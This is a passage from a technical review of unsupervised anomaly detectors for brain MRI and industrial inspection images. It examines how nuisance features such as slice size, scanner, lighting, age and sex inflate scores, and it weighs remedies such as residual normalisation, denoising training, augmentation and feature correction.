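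Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee also ruled out the possibility that the detectors always mark the places where tumours are common. When they exchanged anomaly maps between patients with similar brain areas, the residual models' Dice dropped from 0.50–0.54 to 0.06–0.07. It would have dropped much less if the models always marked those places. A brightness map would also fail after such an exchange, so this result doesn't show whether the detectors rely on brightness.

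Their analysis of individual lesions gives more direct evidence. For REFLECT, a one-standard-deviation increase in a lesion's T2 contrast multiplied the odds of detection by about seven, after accounting for the lesion's volume and position. The estimates for UCCD and cDDPM were smaller and were not distinguishable from no effect in the main analysis. Volume mattered far more than contrast for all three methods.

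Frotscher and colleagues retrained their detectors on 92 healthy T1 scans instead of nearly 3,000, and most of the detectors they could compare had almost the same Dice scores on the validation scans. If detection relied on detailed knowledge of how healthy brains vary, the much larger training set should have helped. But 92 scans still contain about 7,000 slices, which may be enough to learn most of what these networks can use.

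### Slices that contain more brain

Many studies divide each brain scan into horizontal slices and test whether slices with a tumour get higher scores than slices without one. Tumours tend to appear in the large slices through the middle of the brain, whereas slices near the top of the head contain little brain and rarely a tumour. A score that only rises with the amount of brain in a slice will therefore appear to detect tumours.

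The common practice of scoring a slice by its highest voxel makes this likely. Suppose each healthy voxel independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding some high value. A slice with 2,000 brain voxels then has an 18% chance of containing at least one such voxel, and a slice with 15,000 has a 78% chance.

To measure the problem, Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee built a scorer that uses only the brain area of each slice. Its AUROC was 0.884, compared with 0.887 to 0.907 for the three residual models. A scorer based only on how close each slice was to the middle of the brain reached 0.857.

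The slice-level score also doesn't measure where in the slice the detector finds an anomaly. When the researchers flipped UCCD's anomaly maps from left to right, its Dice fell by 0.50 but its slice-level AUROC didn't change. Flipping AnomalyDINO's maps from front to back raised its slice-level AUROC by 0.18.

They then tried to remove the effect of brain area with a covariate-adjusted ROC, which compares each tumour slice only with similar slices. For each tumour slice $j$, they took the tumour-free slices of the same patient that had about the same brain area. The placement value $\pi_j$ is the share of these that score lower than the tumour slice, with ties counting one half. If the tumour slice scores 0.8 and four comparable slices score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, then $\pi_j = 0.75$. The adjusted AUROC is the average over all $n$ tumour slices that have a match:

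$$\text{AROC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \pi_j.$$

The area-only scorer is a check on this method. If the adjustment works, that scorer has no useful information left and should get 0.5. The table gives results for two tolerances, measured in standard deviations (SD) of brain area.

| Scorer | Unadjusted | Adjusted, within 0.2 SD | Adjusted, within 0.05 SD | Own map minus borrowed maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
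| REFLECT | 0.887 | 0.734 | 0.726 | 0.229 |
| UCCD | 0.907 | 0.769 | 0.743 | 0.266 |
| cDDPM | 0.905 | 0.768 | 0.744 | 0.271 |
| AnomalyDINO | 0.598 | 0.620 | 0.624 | 0.124 |
| Brain area only | 0.884 | 0.668 | 0.560 | not tested |

The adjustment failed this check because the area-only scorer still reached 0.668 with the wider tolerance. Most patients have few tumour-free slices as large as their tumour slices, so the tumour slice was often still the larger one in a matched pair. The narrower tolerance reduced this problem, but only 46% of tumour slices then had a match, down from 59%. Matching on position as well left only 11% with a match and raised the area-only scorer's result to 0.915. With one version of a regression adjustment, the area-only scorer reached 0.719, while the best of the four detectors reached 0.551.

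A different control, in the last column of the table, changes the scores instead of the slices. For each patient, Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee took the slice scores of the 50 other patients with the most similar average brain area, aligned them at the first slice containing brain, and tested them against that patient's tumour labels. These borrowed scores contain the general pattern of high scores in the middle of the brain but no information about the patient's tumour. All four detectors did better with the patient's own scores, and the study relies on this result instead of the adjusted AUROC.

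Subtracting the gains from the adjusted values gives a score of about 0.50, or chance, for the borrowed maps, so the detectors responded to something specific to the patient. That could include the patient's exact slice sizes as well as the tumour, because the borrowed scores don't follow those sizes closely. Running the area-only scorer through the same control would show how much slice size matters.

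Slice position can also be a problem in training. Some studies take their "healthy" images from the tumour-free slices of patients, which come disproportionately from the top and bottom of the brain. Frotscher and colleagues raise a separate objection, that such slices hardly count as healthy when the brain has a lesion elsewhere.

### Scanner, lesion size, age and sex

Using separate healthy volunteers avoids that problem, but if they and the patients come from different hospitals, the two groups may differ in scanner, age and sex as well as in disease. Frotscher and colleagues measured how strongly such differences affect detectors. Their results tables cover eight detectors, although the text counts six.

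To study the effect of scanners, they divided T1 scans of stroke patients by whether the training data included scans from the same machines. They also measured the false-positive rate, the share of voxels that a detector wrongly marks, in three groups of healthy people. One group's scans resembled the training data, while the other two groups' scans came from a different collection, one taken at 3 tesla and the other at 1.5 tesla.

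| Detector | Dice, familiar scanners | Dice, unfamiliar scanners | False positives, familiar | False positives, 3 tesla | False positives, 1.5 tesla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disyre | 0.432 | 0.384 | 0.04% | 0.20% | 0.08% |
| ANDi | 0.281 | 0.209 | 0.38% | 0.58% | 0.48% |
| IterMask | 0.113 | 0.090 | 1.7% | 14.2% | 16.0% |
| RIAD | 0.081 | 0.097 | 8.3% | 10.6% | 12.3% |
| FAE | 0.183 | 0.166 | 0.22% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
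| UniAD | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.66% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Reverse Distillation | 0.117 | 0.130 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 8.0% |
| PatchCore | 0.148 | 0.149 | 0.03% | 0.47% | 1.8% |

The first four detectors reconstruct images, and the others use features from a pretrained network. Disyre learns to repair artificial lesions, and ANDi is Frotscher's own diffusion detector.

The team compared patients with similar lesion volumes, so that larger lesions on one set of scanners couldn't explain a difference in performance. In the quarter of patients with the largest lesions, Disyre, ANDi and IterMask did significantly worse on unfamiliar scanners. The feature-based detectors mostly showed no significant drop, although FAE did in the two middle quarters by lesion volume. The team concludes that feature-based detectors are generally more robust.

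The table's results qualify that conclusion. Most feature-based detectors had low accuracy even on familiar scanners, and Disyre did better on unfamiliar scanners than any of them did on familiar ones. PatchCore's Dice was stable, but its false-positive rate was 57 times as high in the 1.5-tesla group as in the familiar one. The three groups contain different people, so the scanner may not explain the whole increase. Even so, a test set with healthy people from a familiar scanner and patients from an old 1.5-tesla machine would make PatchCore look better than it is.

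Lesion volume influenced Dice in all eight detectors, and more strongly than the scanner did. Part of this effect comes from how Dice is calculated. If a detector marks a 90 cm³ lesion perfectly but also marks 5 cm³ of healthy tissue, its Dice is $180/185 = 0.97$. With the same error and a 2 cm³ lesion, its Dice is $4/9 = 0.44$. A lower Dice for multiple sclerosis than for tumours therefore doesn't by itself show that a detector is worse at recognising multiple sclerosis.

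Missed lesions are clearer evidence. In *MIRTO*, the residual models found at least 91% of the large lesions but no more than 12 of the 165 small ones. "Small" meant less than 17.4 cm³, the volume of a ball 3.2 cm across, so some of these lesions were not clinically small.

Frotscher and colleagues studied how age and sex affect the detectors, using scans of 725 healthy people from a project on ageing. All eight detectors marked more healthy tissue as anomalous in older people, although the training scans covered ages 6 to 89. The team attributes this to normal changes in the ageing brain. But some of the marked tissue may be truly abnormal, since small bright spots in the white matter become common with age even in people without symptoms. Among tumour patients, age had no clear effect on Dice except with UniAD, which did worse in older patients.

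If a detector's scores rise with age in healthy people, age can act as a shortcut. When the patients in a test set are older than the healthy controls, the detector will give the patients higher scores even if it can't recognise their disease.

All eight detectors also had more false positives in men than in women. The difference on T1 scans was largest for FAE, which marked 1.05% of healthy voxels in men and 0.60% in women. Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, was 0.77. If both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, this corresponds to an AUROC of

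$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.71,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a test set where all the patients were men and all the controls women, FAE could therefore reach an AUROC of about 0.71 from the volume of tissue it marks, even if none of the patients were ill. For Disyre, with a $d$ of 0.13, the same calculation gives about 0.54.

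## Remedies and how well they are supported

A test set with the same share of men among patients and controls would stop sex from raising FAE's AUROC, but FAE would still mark more healthy tissue as anomalous in men than in women. To remove such a dependence, developers have to change the detector, and they have tried changing the score, the training and the representation that the network reconstructs. The attempts already described include subtracting the score of a perfect copy from a likelihood, averaging different detectors, blurring the input and shrinking the latent code.

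Most papers that propose such a change report accuracy on a standard benchmark, but accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to nuisance features, for instance because the network copies fewer defects. Showing that a remedy reduces dependence on nuisance features requires something closer to the two-by-two test. If the remedy works, changing a nuisance feature should shift the scores of intact images less than before, and defective images should still score clearly higher.

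### Dividing the residual by its usual variation

If normal images often leave a large residual at some edge, a large residual there means little. The obvious correction is to divide the residual at each pixel $i$ by a measure $\sigma_i$ of how much that pixel usually varies in normal images:

$$\tilde{z}_i = \frac{x_i - \hat{x}_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Suppose residuals on normal images have a standard deviation of 0.10 at an edge and 0.02 on a flat surface.

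| Pixel | Residual | $\sigma_i$ | Rescaled residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact edge | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| Faint scratch on the flat surface | 0.10 | 0.02 | 5.0 |
| Deep scratch on the edge | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| Intact flat surface under a brighter lamp | 0.07 | 0.02 | 3.5 |

Division lowers the edge's score, so the faint scratch now ranks above it. But the deep scratch on the edge drops from first to third, behind an intact surface under a new lamp. A lighting change absent from the normal training images can therefore affect the ranking more after the correction than before.

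Solal, Hassanaly and Burgos (2023), in *Leveraging healthy population variability in deep learning unsupervised anomaly detection*, tried this on FDG PET scans of the brain. They trained a variational autoencoder on 452 scans from 178 healthy people. For testing, they lowered the uptake by 30% in scans of 50 other healthy people, following the pattern typical of Alzheimer's disease. The average correlation between the map and the true mask rose from 0.441 to 0.487, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 across the scans.

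The gain is modest, and it may not come from discounting reconstruction errors. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ multiplies every map by the same fixed pattern of weights. If the regions that Alzheimer's disease affects vary little among healthy people, those weights raise the correlation regardless of the network's output. The experiment also varied only the disease, not a nuisance feature.

Solal and colleagues set $\sigma_i$ to the standard deviation of the healthy images, not of their residuals, and this choice can change the score greatly. Suppose a brain region varies between people by 0.20 but the network copies it to within 0.01. A lesion that leaves a residual of 0.10 there scores 0.5 when divided by the spread of the images and 10 when divided by the spread of the residuals. Solal and colleagues acknowledge that model errors remain hard to tell from real anomalies. Both versions also need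 aligned images. Brain scans are usually aligned in preprocessing, but a screw lying loose on a tray is not, so its edge falls on different pixels each time.

### Comparing local structure

Structural similarity compares small patches instead of single pixels. For a patch $p$ of the image and the matching patch $q$ of the reconstruction, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(p,q) = \frac{2\mu_p\mu_q + c_1}{\mu_p^2+\mu_q^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{pq}+c_2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_q^2+c_2},$$

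where $\mu$ is a patch's mean, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{pq}$ the covariance of the two patches. The constants keep the fractions stable, and common values are $c_1 = 0.0001$ and $c_2 = 0.0009$ for intensities between 0 and 1. The first fraction compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. The anomaly map shows $1 - \mathrm{SSIM}$.

$1 - \mathrm{SSIM}$ is much more sensitive to a lost pattern than to a change in brightness. For example, a patch might have stripes that alternate between 0.4 and 0.6. If the network reproduces the stripes 0.1 too bright, the squared error is 0.01 at every pixel and $1 - \mathrm{SSIM}$ is only 0.016. If it replaces them with an even grey of 0.5, the squared error is again 0.01, but $1 - \mathrm{SSIM}$ is 0.92.

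This tolerance for brightness is a drawback when the defect is a stain that darkens the stripes without disturbing them, because the stain scores about 0.02. A blurring network also turns normal fine texture into even grey, so the nuisance error from blurring grows. The tolerance disappears in dark areas, where stripes with brightness values of 0.03 and 0.07 score 0.40 if they come out 0.1 too bright.

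The main evidence remains the 2018 experiment by Bergmann, Löwe and colleagues, which showed a large gain in accuracy on one nanofibrous material but didn't vary the lighting or background.

### Learning to repair damaged images

Training an ordinary autoencoder does not penalize it for copying a defect. Denoising training adds a penalty by damaging normal images and training the network to restore the originals. Kascenas, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) showed in *The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection* that the spatial scale of the noise matters a great deal. They make coarse noise by smoothly enlarging a random 16 × 16 grid to the 128 × 128 pixels of a brain slice, then shift it at random and add it to the image. At test time they add no noise. The table gives average precision for locating lesions. Simplex noise is a smooth random pattern that other researchers had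 proposed.

| Noise in training | Brain MRI | Head CT |
|---|---|---|
| Independent at every pixel | 0.325 | 0.233 |
| Simplex | 0.723 | 0.611 |
| Coarse | 0.833 | 0.693 |

Coarse noise probably worked better than pixel noise because a network can remove pixel noise by averaging neighbouring pixels, which leaves a tumour untouched. Coarse noise forms blobs several pixels wide, so the network has to learn what tissue belongs there. Noise that shifted the whole image by one value also did much worse than coarse noise.

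In the same MRI test, however, a threshold on FLAIR brightness reached 0.798, so the learned detector scored 0.035 higher than a rule that uses no anatomical information. The CT result is better evidence of learning, because those lesions can be brighter or darker than healthy tissue and a single brightness threshold can't find them. Neither test varied a nuisance feature.

Training a network to remove coarse noise could even make its anomaly scores depend more on uneven lighting. Coarse noise and soft shadows both consist of smooth local changes in brightness, so a network that removes the noise will probably remove the shadows too. The residual map is the difference between the input and the reconstruction, so a removed shadow shows up there as an anomaly.

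Other developers paste in artificial defects. Bauer, Nakajima and Müller (2022), in *Self-Supervised Training with Autoencoders for Visual Anomaly Detection*, choose random patches and distort a soft-edged disc into an irregular mask $M$. They then blend foreign content $y$ into the normal image $x$:

$$\hat{x} = M \odot y + (1-M)\odot x,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $\hat{x}$ is here the damaged image, not the reconstruction. The training loss has one term for restoring the damaged area and another for leaving the rest alone.

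Bauer and Müller (2025), in *Noise & Pattern*, extended this with thin curved shapes, real textures and varying opacity. They also added weak Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to both the input and the target, so the network $f$ minimises

$$\|f(\hat{x}+\epsilon)-(x+\epsilon)\|^2.$$

For small noise and a locally linear network, this is equivalent to adding the penalty $\sigma^2\|J-I\|^2$, where $J$ is the matrix of the output's responses to small changes in the input and $I$ is the identity matrix. The penalty favors networks that pass small changes through unchanged, which preserves fine normal detail.

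Bauer and Müller's detector reached an image-level AUROC of 99.9% and a pixel-level AUROC of 99.4% on MVTec AD. In their pictures, networks trained with the noise copy normal regions more sharply and repair defects more cleanly than networks trained without it, so the method plausibly reduces the errors that blur causes. But for the same reason, the network may reproduce a defect as faint as the noise. Bauer and Müller also say that reconstruction alone cannot handle logical anomalies, such as the wrong number of parts.

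They did not test new lighting or backgrounds, and their results may not hold under such changes. Among other detectors of this type, Disyre lost accuracy on unfamiliar scanners, and RIAD lost more than half its score on new backgrounds.

### Varying brightness and background in training

With augmentation, developers brighten a normal image or give it a new background, and instead train the network to reproduce the altered version. The network learns to copy the variation, so the variation leaves little residual. *RoBiS* (2025), a detector for MVTec AD 2, applies simulated exposure changes to half of its training images because that dataset has regular lighting in training and several other kinds in testing.

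You can't tell from the residual why an image is bright. In the earlier two-pixel example, a network that had learned to copy overall brightness also copied an overheated, glowing part perfectly. Training on artificially pale copies of a printed label likewise teaches the network to reproduce faded print. A network that works on small patches may even learn to copy a pale area anywhere, including a bleached spot on an otherwise normal part. *Red PANDA* (Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen, 2022) gives the example of a network that has learned to ignore rotation and may then miss anomalies of orientation.

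Augmentation has also helped little. Chauhan and colleagues found that it did little to improve likelihood scores. *Renormaly* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026) tested ADShift and FiCo, two detectors that train on augmented images to make their features insensitive to changed conditions. The test sets were AeBAD-S, the engine-blade photographs that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues collected, and RobustAD, which shows metal parts, circuit boards and piled bags under real changes in conditions. ADShift had image-level AUROCs of 74.7% on AeBAD-S and 71.3% on RobustAD, and FiCo had 60.1% and 68.9%. A simpler detector with the same pretrained network but no such training had 72.2% and 70.4%.

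Using normal images from the new conditions improved ADShift and FiCo much more than trying to anticipate the variation. With four such images, ADShift reached 80.2% and 85.8%, and FiCo reached 79.4% and 86.6%.

*Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* (2025) notes that lighting, geometry and placement typically stay consistent in industrial automation. In factories where they do, augmentation is hardly needed and would mainly add the risk of hiding colour defects.

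### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

Instead of pixels, many recent detectors reconstruct a pretrained network's features, which describe shapes and textures. *Template-Based Feature Aggregation Network for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Luo, Yao and Yu, 2026) gives two reasons: fine pixel detail is hard to reproduce, and pixel differences carry no meaning about the object.

Reconstructing features doesn't prevent copying. In an ordinary transformer, each position's output is built from the positions most similar to it, so a defect is rebuilt mostly from itself. Luo, Yao and Yu therefore transfer the input's features onto those of a fixed normal image, where normal features have matches but defective ones mostly don't. The network then discards the input and reconstructs from the result. The method reached an image-level AUROC of 98.7% on MVTec AD.

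*Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Hoang and Huynh, 2026) also targets copying. Its method passes the original and reconstructed features through a sigmoid before comparing them, so extreme values have little influence on training. One network for all 15 categories reached 99.0%. Because the anomaly map uses the same comparison, it can understate large deviations. After scaling, a change from 0 to 1 adds 0.053 to the map, but a change from 4 to 8 adds only 0.0003. Both papers report accuracy on standard benchmarks, which can't show whether dependence on nuisance features fell.

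Tests under changed conditions suggest that much of the dependence on irrelevant image features remains. The table gives Cao and colleagues' image-level AUROCs in per cent. Dinomaly and INP-Former both reconstruct pretrained features, and Renormaly is the team's own method. The last two columns show results after each detector received four normal images from the new conditions.

| Detector | MVTec AD | AeBAD-S | RobustAD | AeBAD-S, four images | RobustAD, four images |
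|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 99.1 | 71.1 | 70.8 | 73.1 | 84.8 |
| INP-Former | 99.6 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 83.9 | 86.7 |
| Dinomaly | 99.7 | 79.5 | 73.4 | 87.3 | 88.5 |
| Renormaly | 99.2 | 87.6 | 85.4 | 91.7 | 91.3 |

The drop from the first column to the next two overstates the effect of the conditions, since the products and defects also differ. The gains from four normal images are better evidence, because they are measured on the same test images. Dinomaly gained 15 points on RobustAD this way, without seeing any defects. Comparisons within one dataset also suggest that conditions affect performance. *SuperAD* cites a 51.1% fall in AU-PRO between the regular and mixed lighting of MVTec AD 2 for MSFlow, another detector that uses pretrained features.

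### Correcting the features for new conditions

A detector can fail under a new lamp because its features no longer distinguish defects, or because it still compares them with normal images under the old lamp. Cao and colleagues separated the two with detectors that, like PatchCore, compare features with stored normal ones. They replaced the stored features with those from 16 normal images under the new conditions and measured the recovered fraction

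$$\phi = \frac{A_{\text{new reference}} - A_{\text{changed}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{changed}}},$$

where each $A$ is an AUROC. With four different pretrained networks, the average loss ranged from 20 to 45 points, and the median recovered fraction from 0.93 to 0.99. The features had therefore kept most of the information about defects.

Renormaly prepares this correction before any new images arrive. It applies harmless edits to normal training images, such as changing the brightness, colour temperature or background, and records the directions in which the features move. At test time, it measures how strongly the residual points in each direction, taking the median over all positions in the image. If the median exceeds its usual level in training, the method scales down the residual in that direction across the whole image.

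Suppose a new lamp adds 4 to the residual everywhere, a defect adds another 4 at one spot, and the usual level is 1. The method divides everything by 4, which leaves 1 in the background and 2 at the defect. Deleting the direction would leave 0 at both.

With the team's main pretrained network, this cap raised the AUROC from 84.1% to 87.6% on AeBAD-S and from 83.0% to 85.4% on RobustAD. Deleting the directions instead of capping them gave 86.5% and 83.6%. Capping random directions gave 85.3% and 83.9%, so about a third of the gain didn't depend on identifying the nuisance directions. An older pretrained network improved much more, from 72.2% to 86.1% on AeBAD-S.

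These improvements were measured under changed conditions, so they are stronger evidence than another point gained on MVTec AD. But the method does not correct changes of viewpoint, and it treats a defect that discolours more than half of the image as a change in lighting.

*ShiftSplit-AD* (Muhamath, 2026) uses a similar contrast between broad and local changes, but without simulating edits. It subtracts the nearest normal features from each patch's features and stacks the differences in a matrix. It then splits the matrix into patterns that many patches share and a remainder concentrated in a few, and scores only the remainder.

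In one experiment, Muhamath chose a threshold that flagged 5% of intact bottles, then added noise to the intact images and changed nothing else. The uncorrected detector then flagged all of them, while the corrected one still flagged 5%. This is direct evidence that the correction made the detector less dependent on this nuisance feature, though Muhamath had also used bottles to choose the method's settings.

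The correction also removed defects. On AeBAD-S, overall AUROC rose from 0.678 to 0.729, but AUROC for one type of damage, breakdown, fell from 0.889 to 0.780. On four other MVTec AD categories without added noise, the average AUROC fell from 0.989 to 0.913. Muhamath found that residuals from real defects followed shared patterns at least as much as residuals from noisy intact images.

*SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses up to eight verified normal images from the new conditions. At each image position, it finds the directions in which these images' features differ and removes those directions from the features. For seven detectors, image-level AUROC rose by an average of 13.8 points on MVTec AD 2 and AeBAD-S. The gain varied widely. PatchCore rose from 68.7% to 83.6% on MVTec AD 2 but only from 64.1% to 66.3% on AeBAD-S.

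Han and colleagues state that their method can't separate the effects of new conditions from ordinary variation among normal products. If the calibration images differ in wood grain, the method removes the feature direction in which the grain varies, along with any effect a defect has in that direction. On VisA, which has no deliberate change of conditions, adding the method lowered AnomalyDINO's score from 95.3% to 93.7%.

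### Masking the background

When the nuisance feature is the background, the detector can leave background pixels out of the score. Kascenas and colleagues do this by setting the residual to zero wherever all of a patient's MRI sequences have zero intensity. This is easy in brain scans after software has removed everything outside the brain, but a photograph of a pill needs a separate method to find the pill's outline.

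Diaz-Bone and colleagues measured a fall of about 16 points on pasted backgrounds, which suggests that masking could help industrial detectors considerably. But Kascenas and colleagues used the mask throughout and didn't measure its effect separately. Masking only the score also lets the background affect the result indirectly, because the background still enters the encoder and can change the reconstruction of the object. Preventing this requires masking the input as well.

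A mask can hide defects at the object's outline. If a piece of the object is missing, the image shows background where the piece should be, and an automatic mask will exclude that area.

### Removing a labelled nuisance attribute

Red PANDA requires the user to name the irrelevant attribute, such as the camera angle. Every training image is normal and labeled with its value for that attribute. The encoder learns to spread out the codes of images that share a label, which tends to make the codes of images with different labels overlap. A generator learns to rebuild each image from its code and label, so the code doesn't need to contain the camera angle.

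Cohen and colleagues designed their test to measure nuisance dependence. In SmallNORB, a set of toy photographs, they chose one type of toy for each camera angle and left that combination out of training. For example, the detector may have been trained on trucks and on rear views, but not on trucks from behind. Their false-alarm score is the AUROC for distinguishing these harmless new combinations from familiar normal images, so 0.5 is ideal. A second test used photographs and sketches of shoes, with the type of picture as the nuisance attribute.

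| Method | Toys: detection | Toys: false-alarm score | Shoes: detection | Shoes: false-alarm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN2 | 0.908 | 0.819 | 0.500 | 0.631 |
| MeanShifted | 0.948 | 0.870 | 0.486 | 0.790 |
| CSI | 0.618 | 0.556 | 0.574 | 0.873 |
| Red PANDA | 0.953 | 0.581 | 0.781 | 0.711 |

On the toys, Red PANDA detected anomalies slightly better than MeanShifted, and its false-alarm score was far lower. Ordinary detection accuracy alone would have shown almost no difference between the two. Both columns are necessary, because CSI had an even lower false-alarm score but barely detected any anomalies.

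On the shoe images, Red PANDA detected anomalies best, but its false-alarm score was worse than DN2's. It didn't fully remove the difference between photographs and sketches because that difference is so large. It also needs each label group to contain a roughly similar mix of objects. Red PANDA uses reconstruction only in training and scores images by their distance to the nearest normal codes. The result therefore doesn't show that reconstruction error would become equally insensitive to irrelevant features.

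Labeling the images can take little effort, though the user still has to know which attribute to label. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, sorted the shoe pictures into photographs and sketches with 99.97% accuracy.

### What normal images can't teach

A remedy for shortcut learning may need information beyond the training images about which changes the detector should ignore. Suppose two factories use the same detector, trained on photographs of intact parts taken under one lamp. Each later receives the same unusually bright image, but in the first factory someone has changed the lamp, and in the second the part has overheated. The detector gives both images the same score, although only the second shows a faulty part.

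The same training procedure on the same data gives both factories the same detector. If it flags the image with probability $p$, it is wrong with probability $p$ in the first factory and $1-p$ in the second. The average error across the two is one half for every $p$, so no method that uses only the normal images can do better on average than a coin toss. More photographs under the original lamp don't change this, but photographs of intact parts under the new lamp would help because they add the missing information.

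A detector that handles such a case well must get information about which changes are harmless from another source. Renormaly uses a list of edits that its developers consider harmless, Red PANDA uses labels, and ShiftSplit-AD assumes that harmless changes are broad. Pretrained features also contain assumptions. Cohen and colleagues observe that networks trained to classify objects tend to emphasise the main object in the centre of the image and ignore other attributes.

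Even labelled anomalies wouldn't be enough on their own. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) considers classifiers trained on labelled examples when the link between a nuisance feature and the label can change from one setting to another. Without further knowledge, no method can then guarantee better-than-chance performance in every setting.

Knowing which variation is irrelevant doesn't always solve the problem either. Cao and colleagues prove that a reversible change shared by all images removes no information, but that variation from image to image can. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 among intact parts and a defect raises it by 2. The best possible AUROC is then $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.92$, and it doesn't change if a new lamp adds the same amount to the feature in every image. If the lamp flickers and adds random variation with a standard deviation of 2, the total standard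 deviation becomes $\sqrt{5}$ and the best AUROC falls to $\Phi(2/\sqrt{10}) \approx 0.74$. No correction to the score can recover the difference. The factory would have to steady the lamp, measure its brightness for each image, or use a feature that the flicker doesn't affect.
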